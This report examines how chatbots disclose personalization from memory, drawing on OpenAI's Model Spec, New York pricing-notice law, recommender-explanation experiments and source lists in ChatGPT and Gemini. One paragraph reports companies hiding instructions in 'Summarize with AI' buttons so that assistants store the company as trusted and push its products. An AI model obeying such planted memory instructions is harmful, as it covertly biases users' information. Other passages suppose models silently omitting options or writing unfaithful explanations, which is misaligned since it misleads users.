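KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, sets out the Model Spec's main rules on memory. A model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is stale, misread or unsuitable for the audience. For example, if a user once told the model that she was pregnant, it must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. The model should distinguish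 what the user said from what it inferred. When a matter is unclear or sensitive, or when a mistake would have serious consequences, it should state its assumption or ask.

Two of the rules directly concern disclosure. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization, and the model should answer questions about its use of context fully and correctly. The first rule could mean that the model should tell users what personalization did, or equally that it should personalize so well that nobody needs to ask. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarizes the section as telling the model to integrate information "silently or naturally" when possible, which fits the second reading better.

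The duty to answer questions is clearer, but it helps only users who already suspect something, and only if the model can correctly report what influenced it. Illingworth writes that asking his tool to state its rules would not have revealed the line that was filtering his papers.

Other parts of the Spec limit what personalization may do. OpenAI ranks its principles by how easily they can be overridden. Implicit signals can override guidelines, the weakest kind, and in 2025 OpenAI named user history as one such signal. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level principle. According to Mowshowitz, the new version keeps this structure. It also keeps the Spec's "red-line principles", which in 2025 included a commitment that personalization in ChatGPT should never override anything above a guideline.

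Honesty was a user-level principle in the 2025 version. A memory that someone dislikes bad news might therefore justify a gentler tone, but could not justify hiding the news. OpenAI also considered a model to be lying by omission if it deliberately withheld information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". Whether silent personalization breaks this rule depends largely on what counts as deliberate, since a model that leaves out half the options because of a profile may not have decided to withhold them.

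The 2026 text comes closer to this problem. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency by replacing the person's judgment with its own. Silently narrowing a list of careers or treatments seems to do this. However, Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The answer in the pregnancy example is obvious because hardly anyone would want the model to tell the colleagues.

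These are also goals rather than descriptions. As KIberblick points out, OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### New York's notice for personalized prices

New York already requires a personalization notice for prices. Under its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, a business that uses a customer's personal data to set a price by algorithm must display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The National Retail Federation, a trade group, challenged the law as a violation of free speech. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October 2025, Stempel reported for Reuters. The state had held off enforcement during the lawsuit, and Loeb & Loeb's *Now Enforceable in New York* told businesses they now had to comply.

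The federation appealed that month (MLex, *US retail group appeals New York algorithmic-pricing law ruling*, 2025), and the appeal was still pending in February 2026. The briefs from outside groups repeat much of the dispute about chatbots. The Washington Legal Foundation objected to a "large and ominous disclaimer" and argued that New York had failed to show any public harm (*National Retail Federation v. James*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) defended the law, arguing that companies analyse personal data to find the most each customer would pay.

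Shoppers learn little from the required sentence except that personalization occurred. They don't learn which data the seller used or whether other people are paying more or less, and the sentence could appear beside a discount. A label under a chatbot's answer that said only "personalized for you" would have the same defect as the bare notice in the renting example.

Some lawmakers have gone further and banned the practice. On 12 November 2026 the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 to ban businesses from using personal data to charge people different prices for the same product. The ban carries fines of up to $1,000 per violation and exempts genuine discounts and loyalty schemes. Smalley reports that Seattle passed a ban in October and that New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland already have similar laws. New York's state legislature passed its own bill in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul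 had not signed it by mid-November.

A ban on personalization is harder to justify for chatbots than for pricing. A shop that uses personal data to raise a price gains at the customer's expense, but a chatbot that uses a remembered allergy usually helps the user, and a ban would remove that benefit. Disclosure makes more sense where personalization is often helpful but sometimes harmful, and where the user can tell which.

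A ban may also be harder to defend in an American court. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) discusses a September ruling on software that recommends rents to landlords. Judge Valerie Caproni treated the recommendations as commercial speech and temporarily blocked part of a New York law that restricted their use, though she called it a "close call". Devlin thinks laws that restrict pricing recommendations are now the most open to legal challenge. A rule that only requires a notice raises a different question, the one in the retailers' appeal.

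### Which changes are material?

Medical law has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because a doctor can't tell a patient everything. Courts once generally required doctors to disclose whatever doctors customarily disclosed. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a US appeals court instead required them to disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant when deciding about treatment. The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), and added risks that the doctor knows, or should know, would matter to the particular patient.

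The old professional standard would suit AI companies, since their own current practice would define their duty. The reasonable-person standard puts the user's decision first, and OpenAI came close to it in 2025 when it told its models to be forthright about anything "a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". Under the addition in *Montgomery*, a chatbot would also have to disclose changes that this particular user would care about, and the memories that change an answer may also be the best evidence of which changes those are.

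Six cases show how the test works.

A change in reading level usually doesn't matter. If a chatbot knows that a user is twelve and explains photosynthesis in short sentences, the child learns the same thing an adult would. The change does matter if the simpler version leaves out something useful, as some answers to plainly worded medical questions did.

Personalization can be material even when the user is only choosing a restaurant. If the chatbot remembers that the user is vegetarian, this changes where they eat, but they expect it, and the phrase "vegetarian places nearby" discloses it. Users are less likely to expect the chatbot to leave out expensive restaurants because it guesses from their habits that they want a cheap meal, and someone planning an anniversary dinner would want to know. A few words are enough in both cases because the stakes are low.

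Job suggestions can affect years of someone's life. If a physics graduate asks about careers and the chatbot leaves out field research because she has small children, the change is clearly material, and she can't see it. The chatbot should tell her what it left out and why. If it dropped field research because she is a woman, it should restore the option instead of disclosing the omission. The 2025 Spec had a fairness rule against showing preference based on protected traits when helping people make decisions, unless the law or the context required it. Neither users nor developers could override that rule.

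With medical risks, it matters whether personalization adds a warning or removes one. The man with heartburn gets an extra warning because of his HIV drug, and he needs to know that the warning depends on his medicines, partly so that he can correct the chatbot if he has since changed treatment. But if a chatbot leaves out a serious side effect because it remembers that a user is anxious, a reasonable person would want to know the side effect itself. A note saying that the chatbot had adjusted the answer for an anxious reader would be a poor substitute.

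A personalized price is material almost by definition, since it changes what the buyer pays. Chatbots can also affect spending without changing any price, for example by recommending a $900 camera to a user who seems wealthy and a $400 one to everyone else. New York's notice does not seem to apply in that case, because each camera costs the same for all buyers. The user would still have good reason to want to know about the cheaper camera.

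One of OpenAI's own examples of a political question is whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, for which the 2025 Spec called for the main arguments on each side. A chatbot that remembers a user is conservative might put the argument about economic growth first and give it the most space. Even if every sentence is true and both sides appear, the user may come away thinking that a balanced survey favours the view they already held. That change is material, even though it affects only order and emphasis. It also goes beyond what the 2025 Spec allowed a memory to do, because objectivity was a user-level principle that only an explicit request could set aside.

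## What research on recommender systems and personalized news has found

Recommender systems are programs that choose films, products or news stories for each user. Researchers began testing ways to explain those choices more than twenty years before ChatGPT gained a memory feature, and their experiments offer evidence on whether telling people about personalization helps them. Explanations often changed what people chose or how satisfied they felt, but improved their judgement much less reliably.

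### Seven things an explanation can be for

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, Tintarev and Masthoff distinguish seven aims that an explanation can have. The examples in the table are invented and involve a booking site recommending a hotel.

| Aim | What the explanation should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain how the system works | "We compared this hotel with the ones you booked before" |
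| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | "Not bringing the children this time? Change this" |
| Trust | Increase users' confidence in the system | "Most guests liked the last hotel we suggested" |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | "Large rooms, but there is a nightclub next door" |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | "Only one room left at this price" |
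| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | "The cheapest hotel near the station" |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more enjoyable to use | "A cosy spot for your birthday weekend" |

These aims can conflict. The line about the nightclub is the most useful one to a guest who wants to sleep, but it will lose the site bookings. It also doesn't explain how the software chose the hotel, and noise may have had nothing to do with that choice. The line about earlier bookings accurately describes the software's method but doesn't help the guest sleep. Even transparency and trust can conflict, since a guest who learns that the site relied on a single trip in 2019 may sensibly trust it less.

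The argument for disclosure depends mainly on transparency, scrutability and effectiveness. A chatbot company that judges its disclosure notices by how many users keep chatting is measuring something closer to persuasiveness, and notices that leave users no better informed could still score well.

### Persuading people and informing them

*Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl, 2000) reported an early and influential experiment on how persuasive explanations are. The experiment used MovieLens, a film site that predicts a user's rating from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Seventy-eight users saw 21 different displays explaining a recommendation and rated how likely they would be to see the film, from 1 to 7. A simple bar chart of how similar users had rated the film scored highest, averaging about 5.3. Displays that added no information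 scored about 4.5. Some explanations scored even lower, including statistics on how closely other users' tastes correlated with the viewer's, which people found hard to understand.

In a follow-up survey, 86% of users wanted MovieLens to add explanations for its recommendations. The researchers could not establish whether the explanations helped users choose better films.

Bilgic and Mooney (2005) took up that question in *Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion*. A shop may be happy if an explanation sells a book, but a reader wants to know whether the book is any good. They therefore measured effectiveness in three steps:

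1. The user sees only the explanation and rates the book.
2. The user reads about the book online, as a substitute for reading the book itself.
3. The user rates the book again.

The error is the first rating minus the second, so it is positive when the explanation led someone to overrate the book and negative when it led them to underrate it. Bilgic and Mooney tested three explanations with 34 participants: a bar chart of similar readers' ratings, a list of keywords from the book's description, and a list of the user's own past ratings that had most influenced the recommendation. The bar chart led people to overrate books, while the keywords gave them a more accurate idea. The type of display that MovieLens users had found most convincing was therefore a poor guide to quality, though the sample was small.

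Averages can hide errors on this measure. If one reader rates a book three points too high and another rates it three points too low, the average error is zero even though both misjudged it. Tintarev and Masthoff therefore also averaged the size of each error, regardless of direction. They used the measure to test whether an explanation works better when it mentions the features a particular user cares about.

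In one experiment, 47 people each judged four digital cameras. One group always saw the type, brand and price. In a second group, each person saw the three features they had named as most important, such as zoom or weight. A third group saw a bar chart of customer reviews. Participants then read reviews on Amazon and rated the cameras again.

| Explanation | Average error, in points | Rating of the explanation, out of 7 | Gave no first opinion of the camera |
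|---|---|---|---|
| Same three features for everyone | 1.14 | 2.38 | 16.7% |
| The user's own three features | 1.88 | 3.27 | 1.6% |
| Bar chart of reviews | 1.77 | 2.83 | 23.9% |

People preferred the personalized explanations and almost always felt able to give an opinion with them, but made worse judgements. Their judgements may have been worse because personalized explanations can leave out other important facts, though the experiment did not test this. For example, someone who cares about zoom might learn that the zoom is excellent but not that the camera costs £1,500.

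Tintarev and Masthoff acknowledge a weakness in this result. The error calculation excluded people who answered "no opinion", and far more people gave that answer with the standard explanations than with the personalized ones. If the least certain people were excluded from the standard group, its average error would look smaller than it should. But in one of their film experiments, with 33 people, the standard explanations had both fewer "no opinion" answers and a smaller average error (0.96 against 1.33), although the difference in error was not statistically significant. The Amazon reviews were also overwhelmingly positive, which makes them an imperfect substitute for owning a camera.

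Even so, explanations can help people form an opinion. In another experiment, 48 people judged short films before watching them, first from the title and then from an explanation. The share of "no opinion" answers fell from 35.6% with the title alone to 15.9% with an explanation.

These experiments personalized only the explanation. The software picked the films and cameras at random from a fixed set, so the errors cannot have come from bad recommendations. Chatbots, by contrast, can tailor both an answer and the reason they give for it. A chatbot that remembers a user's love of zoom might recommend a camera for its zoom and then mention only the zoom when explaining why.

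### Explanations written by language models

Most early explanations of recommendations came from templates, with a blank for the actor's name or the price. A language model can write a fluent paragraph about any item for any user. For *On explaining recommendations with Large Language Models*, Said (2025) searched for research on such explanations published between late 2022 and late 2024. Of the 232 articles he found, only six directly addressed using language models to explain recommendations.

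In a user study, *Leveraging ChatGPT for Automated Human-centered Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Silva, Marinho and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT recommend films and explain its choices. Users found personalized explanations more effective than generic ones when they did not know the film. Silva and colleagues asked people how they perceived the explanations, whereas Tintarev and Masthoff's camera experiment compared people's first ratings with their later ones. A personalized explanation could easily do well on the first measure and badly on the second, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

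A language model can also write a fluent explanation that misstates why an item was recommended. For example, a streaming service might promote a thriller because it is new and popular, then give a language model the user's viewing history and ask for a reason to watch it. The model might write that the film suits someone who enjoys slow mysteries. That could be true and useful, but it would not faithfully disclose what influenced the choice. A template tied to the recommender's own data can mislead in this way too, but a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything in the catalogue.

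### Understanding and trust

In *The effects of transparency on trust*, Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2008) tested whether people trust a recommender more when they can see its reasons. Their system recommended works from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam that shared an artist, theme, period or technique with artworks the user had rated highly. Participants had to choose six works for a short presentation about their taste in art. One version gave no reasons, another had a "why?" link that listed the features a recommended work shared with the user's favourites, and a third showed the system's confidence as a percentage.

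People with the "why?" link included a median of two recommended works among the six they chose, compared with one for people who had no explanation. But they did not trust the system significantly more or consider it more competent. Asked whether they would let the system shortlist artworks for a free print, 10 of 19 people with the link said yes, compared with 11 of 22 without it. The confidence percentages made no significant difference to any of these outcomes.

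Even the positive result is hard to interpret. Accepting more recommendations is good only if the recommendations are good, and explanations can lead people to accept bad advice too. The analysis also excluded people in the "why?" group who never clicked the link, which probably makes explanations look more influential than they would be in ordinary use.

Cramer and colleagues did find that the link helped people understand the system. They compared 21 participants' descriptions of how the system worked with how it really worked, and those who had the link described it more accurately. But how well these participants thought they understood the system did not correlate with how well they actually understood it. A company that asks users whether a notice made things clear will therefore learn little about whether it did.

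A companion paper, *The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence* (Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues, 2008), is more encouraging. It found that people's opinion of the system's competence was related to its actual competence only when they could see the basis for its recommendations. This is a better result for disclosure than a general rise in trust would be, because users ought to trust a bad recommender less.

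### Making personalized news legible

Legibility is how well an ordinary person can see and understand what a system does with their data. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé proposed the idea for automated decisions in 2017, combining transparency with comprehensibility. A news site that published the 400 numerical weights in a reader's profile would be transparent, but few readers could understand them.

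Transparency about recommendations matters more for news than for films, partly because readers have an interest in knowing what they are missing. It is also harder to achieve. Tintarev, Knijnenburg and Willemsen point out in *Measuring the benefit of increased transparency and control in news recommendation* that both personalization and editorial selection determine which stories and viewpoints people see. A reader who opens a news app and finds three articles about mortgages can't tell whether the editors chose them as the story of the day or the software chose them because it detected that the reader is house-hunting.

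Readers generally say they want to know why a service chose particular news articles for them. In *Do News Consumers Want Explanations for Personalized News Rankings?* (2017), ter Hoeve, Heruer and colleagues surveyed users of Blendle, a Dutch service that sold individual articles from many newspapers and gave each subscriber a personal selection. Of the 120 respondents, 65 wanted to know why Blendle chose articles for them, 24 "somewhat" wanted to know, 26 did not, and 5 were unsure. The researchers had emailed 541 people, and those who responded may have been more interested in explanations than those who didn't.

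The researchers also showed respondents five kinds of explanation, such as "Because you like politics" and a bar chart of several factors. None was clearly more popular than the others. Opinions of the bar chart varied most, so it may have split people into those who liked it and those who disliked it.

Blendle then added reasons to its real service for 24 days and compared users who could see them with users who could not. The reasons appeared only if a user moved the cursor over a small "i" icon, and 9.8% of the users who had this option ever looked at one. Of the users who opened an article, about 1% had seen the reason for it in the preceding two minutes. The reasons had no significant effect on how many articles people opened, which is unsurprising given how few people saw them. Even a larger effect would not have shown that the reasons were useful, because the number of articles opened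 measures persuasion.

The reason that people looked at most often was unrelated to personalization. It was that the editors considered the article one of the day's best, "no matter your preferences". People may have looked at it most often only because these articles were at the top of the page. Blendle gave all its readers the same must-read stories each day alongside their personal ones, partly to keep them out of filter bubbles. But in the test, the editors' pick note was behind the same icon as the other reasons, so few readers saw it.

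Blendle's staff had devised plausible reasons for the test, but these did not necessarily match what the ranking software had done. A year later, *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System* (ter Hoeve, Schuth and colleagues, 2018) introduced LISTEN, a method for producing accurate reasons. LISTEN changes one piece of information about an article at a time, such as how well the topic matches the reader's interests, and checks how much the ranked list changes. The stated reason is the piece of information that changes the list most when altered. Repeating this for every article is slow, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict the results.

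Blendle's users behaved much the same with these accurate reasons as they had with the invented ones. This should reassure companies that worry honest explanations will drive readers away. It also means that a company can't tell from clicks whether an explanation is true, and one that tests its notices only by watching user behaviour could keep inaccurate ones for years.

### Profiles, editorial values and control

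Explaining why a single article was recommended may do little to help readers understand their news as a whole. Sullivan, Bountouridis and colleagues (2019), in *Reading News with a Purpose*, proposed showing readers their profiles instead, at three levels. The first shows readers what data the site holds about them and what they have read. The second compares them with other readers, for example by showing their monthly mix of topics beside the average. The third lets them choose a goal and see recommendations that serve it. Sullivan and colleagues warn that readers who see the second level's comparison may drift towards the average.

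They tested the third level with data from *Het Financieele Dagblad*, a Dutch financial newspaper. They showed 58 Americans a map of news topics, with darker circles for familiar topics and lines joining similar ones. Each person picked three topics to read about under the goal "Broaden your Horizons" and three under "Discover the Unexplored". People chose less familiar topics under the second goal, but the difference was tiny, though statistically significant, with average familiarity scores of 1.00 and 1.01. The goal did not significantly affect how similar the chosen topics were to what the person already read.

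The participants also saw someone else's profile, which each had chosen as the closest match from those of four real Dutch readers. The researchers recorded only what people intended to read. The experiment suggests that readers respond to a stated goal, but it can't show whether seeing their own profile makes news easier to understand.

Van Drunen, Helberger and Bastian (2019), in *Know your algorithm*, asked what news organizations ought to explain. They start from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which in some circumstances entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The law does not specify what information is meaningful, and Van Drunen and colleagues argue that this depends on what is at risk. Someone refused a loan needs different information from someone whose news has been personalized, because the news reader's interest is in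 being able to receive information.

For news, they prioritize the effect of personalization on the user's news diet and the role of editorial values in the algorithm. They are more doubtful about explanations of individual recommendations and about counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have had to be different for them to get another result.

In a hypothetical example, a news app shows a reader 300 stories over a month, each with an accurate label such as "because you read about football". Personalization has reduced the number of foreign news stories from 45 to six. The reader couldn't discover this by checking the labels, because they appear only on the stories that were shown. One sentence a month comparing the mix of stories with and without personalization would be more informative than all the labels.

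Editorial values are just as hard for readers to see. Two newspapers with identical data about a reader would show the same label about that reader's interests, even if one boosts local reporting and the other boosts whatever keeps people on the page.

In practice, publishers have explained little of this. *Explanations of news personalisation across countries and media types* (Bastian, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2020) studied the privacy policies of news outlets in Brazil, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and concluded that most outlets treated their recommenders as black boxes. Van Drunen and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which only 29% of respondents knew that an algorithm makes most decisions about what appears in a person's news feed.

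*User perspectives on the news personalisation process* (Monzer, Moeller and colleagues, 2020) reports on four focus groups that asked online news readers in Germany how they saw their own part in news personalization. The paper treats trust and agency, or readers' power to influence what the system does, as among the building blocks of useful personalized news. On this view, telling readers about personalization is only partly useful unless they can also control it.

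*More Than Justifications*, a 2025 study, analyses 586 responses to open questions about news recommenders. More than half of the participants were inclined to turn personalization off, most often because they worried about bias or filter bubbles or preferred general news. When asked what they needed to know to trust recommendations, most mentioned the source of each news item, such as the newspaper or agency. They wanted this information at least as much as they wanted to know what the software had inferred about them. These are stated intentions, though, and the Blendle experiment shows that stated interest and actual use can differ greatly.

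### What audits of search and news measured

The fear behind many of these answers comes from *The Filter Bubble* (2011), in which the activist Eli Pariser argued that personalization was quietly putting each person in a separate world of information. He described two friends who searched Google for "BP" during the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. One got investment information and the other got news about the spill.

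Comparing a single pair of searches, or of chatbot answers, can't show that personalization caused the difference. Google might have been testing a new ranking, or the two friends' searches might have reached different data centres. Researchers therefore began auditing search engines by sending them controlled queries from outside and comparing the results.

A common measure of similarity between two lists is the number of results they share divided by the number of distinct results across both. If two people each get ten links and eight are the same, there are 12 distinct links, so the overlap is 8/12, or 67%. This measure ignores order, so auditors usually add a second one that counts how many links moved.

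For *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), Hannak, Sapiezynski and colleagues had 200 people run the same searches from their own Google accounts, and ran each search at the same moment from control accounts with no history. To account for variation unrelated to personalization, they subtracted the differences among the controls from the differences between the controls and the real users. On average, personalization changed 11.7% of results. Links near the bottom changed more than those near the top, and the only causes the researchers could detect were being logged in and the user's location.

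Later audits focused on politics and mostly found small effects. Before Germany's 2017 election, more than 4,000 volunteers installed a browser plug-in that searched Google for the names of parties and politicians at set times. *What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2019) found that the results left little room for personalization and that much of the variation came from where people lived. In *Burst of the Filter Bubble?*, Haim, Graefe and Brosius (2018) created artificial users with different interests and found only minor effects on the diversity of their Google News results.

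News recommendations can also be a problem when everyone gets the same ones. Nechushtai and Lewis (2019), in *What kind of news gatekeepers do we want machines to be?*, asked 168 Americans to search Google News for Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump during the 2016 campaign. People of different political leanings in different states got very similar stories, but on average, five news organizations accounted for 69% of the recommendations. This concentration also matters to anyone worried about narrow news diets, and a disclosure about personalization would not reveal it because personalization was not the cause.

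Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, studied the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans who regularly read news. The articles people reached through search engines and social media were more ideologically divided than those they reached by going directly to a news site, but they also included more from the side people disagreed with. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search*, compared the results people saw during two US election cycles with the links they followed. Political identity had a small and inconsistent relationship with what Google showed them, and a stronger one with what they chose to read.

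Together, these studies give little support to Pariser's claim as it applies to search engines and news aggregators. People with different politics mostly saw similar results, and the differences came more from their own choices than from the software. Heavily ranked social media feeds are a different case, but replacing Facebook's usual feed with a chronological one for three months did not measurably change people's political attitudes.

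The audits found small effects largely because the systems they tested personalized very little, so they are not evidence that strong personalization would be harmless. Chatbots can use far more information about each person, and the experiments with salary advice and user profiles produced much larger changes than 11.7% of a list of links. Some audits also used artificial users with only a few days of history, whereas a ChatGPT account may have years.

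### From ranked lists to written answers

Several findings should apply fairly well to chatbots. People rarely open explanations hidden behind an icon, and there is no reason to expect them to open a panel under a chatbot's reply more often. They may like an explanation that makes their judgement worse, and they are bad at telling whether they have understood the system.

The largest difference between recommender systems and chatbots is that a ranked list shows the alternatives. If a film site puts a thriller first because of someone's history, the user can still scroll down to the comedies and see that they were ranked lower. A chatbot that recommends the thriller in a paragraph usually doesn't mention what came second. Even when it lists three films, the user can't scroll down to the twentieth. Explaining why an item was included is less useful in a chatbot, because the user may most need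 to know about an item that was left out.

Recommenders also do not change the items they recommend. Two Blendle readers might see different articles, but if both opened the same one, they read the same words. They could discuss it, and a critic could point out an error that appeared in everyone's copy. A chatbot can write a separate article for each reader. Personalization can then affect which facts the article includes, and an explanation like "because you often read about politics" leaves most of that effect unexplained.

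Faithful explanations are harder to produce for chatbots than for news recommenders. LISTEN, a method for explaining news rankings, could change one known input and record how the order of the list changed. A chatbot's answer can also change by chance, and someone has to interpret the differences between two pieces of prose.

Effectiveness is also harder to measure for chatbots. To measure it for book recommendations, Bilgic and Mooney needed users to give a second rating after finding out what the book was like. A viewer knows within two hours whether a film was good, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to buy a house may not know for ten years whether the advice was right, and someone who asks for the day's news may never find out what the answer left out. Users of recommenders gradually learn how far to trust them by trying what they suggest, while chatbot users often get no such feedback.

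Chatbot users can correct a wrong assumption by replying, whereas Blendle readers who disagreed with a reason could do little from the label itself. Tintarev and Masthoff call this ability to tell a system it is wrong "scrutability", but chatbot users can use it only if they know what the chatbot assumed.

### Does memory change the news a chatbot gives?

As of 9 April 2026, no study had directly tested how personalization affects the news and sources that chatbots present, according to *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026). In the closest evidence, researchers at MIT and Penn State examined 38 people's interactions with several models, with and without memory, and found that chatbots could reflect a user's political views back at them. This makes it plausible that memory slants news answers, but it does not show which stories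 or outlets a chatbot would leave out.

The question of disclosure is pressing because some people turn to chatbots for news thinking they are less biased than news publishers. Nick Hagar, a researcher at Northwestern University, interviewed 20 people who all preferred using AI to going directly to a publisher, partly for this reason, according to CJR. Readers of a partisan newspaper usually know its politics and can allow for them, but someone who believes that a chatbot is neutral has no reason to do so, even if its answers lean towards their own views.

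The slant might come from a company rather than the user. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking one could cause a person's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. The researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. If a publisher did the same, a user's assistant might favour that publisher's reporting for months, and the planted memory would look like one of the user's own preferences.

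A direct test would have to ask the same news question with and without memory at the same time, because the news changes by the hour. It would also have to record more than the shared links that the search audits counted, because two answers can cite the same five articles and still give different accounts of a strike, one leading with the workers' pay and the other with the cancelled trains.

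## Naming the personal information behind an answer

ChatGPT and Gemini already tell users something about the personal information behind an answer, mostly through a source list of the memories, chats, files or emails that contributed. A source list can expose simple mistakes, such as an outdated address, but it is much less useful for finding out how the personal information changed the answer.

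### Source lists in ChatGPT and Google's products

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), a product announcement from May, introduced a source list for all of ChatGPT's models. When ChatGPT uses personal information, a Sources button may appear under the reply. It opens a list that can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and emails. OpenAI says a user may be able to open a source, correct or delete a saved memory, or mark a source as not relevant. If the user shares the chat, other people don't see the list.

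Gemini shows the label "Previous chats" under a response that drew on earlier conversations, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*. A similar label, "Your saved info", covers facts that the user asked Gemini to remember, though Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says only that it will "usually" appear. Google warns that Gemini may display either label incorrectly, so the presence or absence of a label doesn't prove whether Gemini used the information.

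AI Mode, the chatbot in Google Search, puts the disclosure inside the answer. 9to5Google's *AI Mode rolling out Personal Intelligence to make Google Search ‘uniquely yours’* describes notices such as "Checking Connected Apps" that appear while the system works, and small Gmail and Google Photos icons in the text. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported in early 2026 that users can tap an icon to open the email or photo.

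An icon beside a sentence is more informative than a list at the bottom, because it shows which part of the answer the email affected. But like a label on a news story, it can't mark what personalization left out.

The email may also differ from what the model read. Google explains that AI Mode can work from summaries, excerpts and inferences drawn from a user's emails and photos. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, describes how such an inference can go wrong. Gemini might see hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and assume that the user loves golf, when the user is there out of love for their son, who plays. A source list would correctly show the photos, but the user would still have to guess what Gemini had concluded from them.

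### Incomplete lists

OpenAI acknowledges that its list "may not show every factor that shaped an answer". For example, the list may show some of the most relevant past chats instead of all the chats that ChatGPT searched and referenced. OpenAI says it will make the list more comprehensive over time.

Facebook's ad explanations show why it matters which personal information a company leaves out. Users could click "Why am I seeing this?" on an ad and read a short reason. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested these explanations by buying ads and choosing the targeting themselves, so they knew what a complete explanation would contain. The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Facebook showed at most one of the interests or similar attributes that the advertiser had selected, and it tended to choose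 the most common one.

That rule hides the attributes that users would most want to know about. Suppose an advertiser targets people interested in both diabetes treatment and music. Far more people are interested in music, so the explanation would mention music. Andreou and colleagues pointed out that a dishonest advertiser could add a common attribute to conceal a sensitive one.

No advertiser is trying to manipulate a chatbot's source list, at least when the chatbot draws only on the user's own files. But a short list still needs a rule for choosing what to show, and OpenAI has not published the one it uses. "Most relevant" could mean closest in topic to the question, which is easy for software to calculate, or it could mean the sources that most influenced the answer, which are much harder to identify.

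### Retrieved, mentioned and influential

Personal information can play three parts in an answer. The system may retrieve it, by fetching the text and giving it to the model. The answer may mention it. It may also influence the answer, meaning that the answer would probably have been different without it.

In one of OpenAI's examples from the launch, a user asks ChatGPT which new tea place to try. ChatGPT replies that the user often goes to Asha Tea House and seems to prefer Taiwanese high-mountain teas to sugary boba. It suggests four other places and adds that the first would be good for "post-climb decompression".

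ChatGPT mentions the user's taste for high-mountain tea, which probably influenced the answer. It also mentions the user's climbing, but that may have contributed only the phrase about climbing. The most influential fact was presumably that the user lives in San Francisco, because all the suggestions depend on it, yet ChatGPT never states this assumption. A user who had just moved away would spot the mistake, but someone planning a trip might not realize that ChatGPT had ignored the trip. ChatGPT may also have retrieved old chats that had no effect on the answer.

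Users need to know which information influenced an answer. A list of everything retrieved would include those useless chats, while a list of only what the answer mentioned would leave out San Francisco. OpenAI seems to promise the influential information on its help page, which describes sources that "contributed to personalization", but it doesn't explain how ChatGPT works out what contributed. VentureBeat describes the list as the model's own report, separate from the logs that businesses keep of what their software retrieved, and warns that the two could conflict. Malcolm Harkins, an executive at the security company HiddenLayer, told the site that the feature was "directionally useful but insufficient on its own".

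Even a rough list can help users catch some errors. Venkatachary gives the example of a user who likes coffee shops, asks Gemini to plan a trip to Australia, and gets an itinerary built around coffee. If Gemini shows the reason, the user can tell it to plan a normal holiday. But the correction may not last. In another of Venkatachary's examples, a user says they don't usually eat steak, and a week later Gemini suggests a steakhouse.

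### When an assistant should mention what it remembers

Google and OpenAI have somewhat different policies on mentioning personal information in the answer itself. Woodward, a Google vice president, writes that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" what it used from connected apps so that users can check it. OpenAI's Model Spec of 29 October 2026 discourages mentioning context merely because it is available. In Mowshowitz's summary, it favours working the context in silently or naturally.

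An assistant that explains every remembered detail becomes tiresome, but if it uses them without saying so, the user has to rely on the source list. The earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) committed the company to transparency about the "important rules and reasons" behind its models' behaviour. OpenAI provides this mainly by publishing the rules, so someone who has read them all still can't tell why ChatGPT left a particular job off a list.

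According to OpenAI, users can also say which topics ChatGPT should bring up, and when, through its memory summary, a page describing what ChatGPT knows about them. The page has a "Don't mention this again" button, which "reduces future references to the information" but doesn't delete the original source, according to OpenAI's help page.

ChatGPT may mention a personal detail less often but still be just as influenced by it. A man who has told ChatGPT about his stammer might get tired of hearing about it, press the button, and later ask for ideas for a new career. If ChatGPT no longer mentions the stammer but still leaves out teaching and sales because of it, he is worse off than before, because he can no longer see the reason and object to it.

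OpenAI's help page is unclear about whether this could happen. The same passage suggests that users can instead tell ChatGPT "not to use the information", and says the result "changes personalization behavior". The man would probably want ChatGPT to stop using the fact. But a woman whose dog has died might want ChatGPT to remember the death, so that it doesn't suggest dog-friendly hotels, but never mention the dog. One button can't serve both of them, so separate "don't mention" and "don't use" controls would make the choice clear.

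### Users ask instead of clicking

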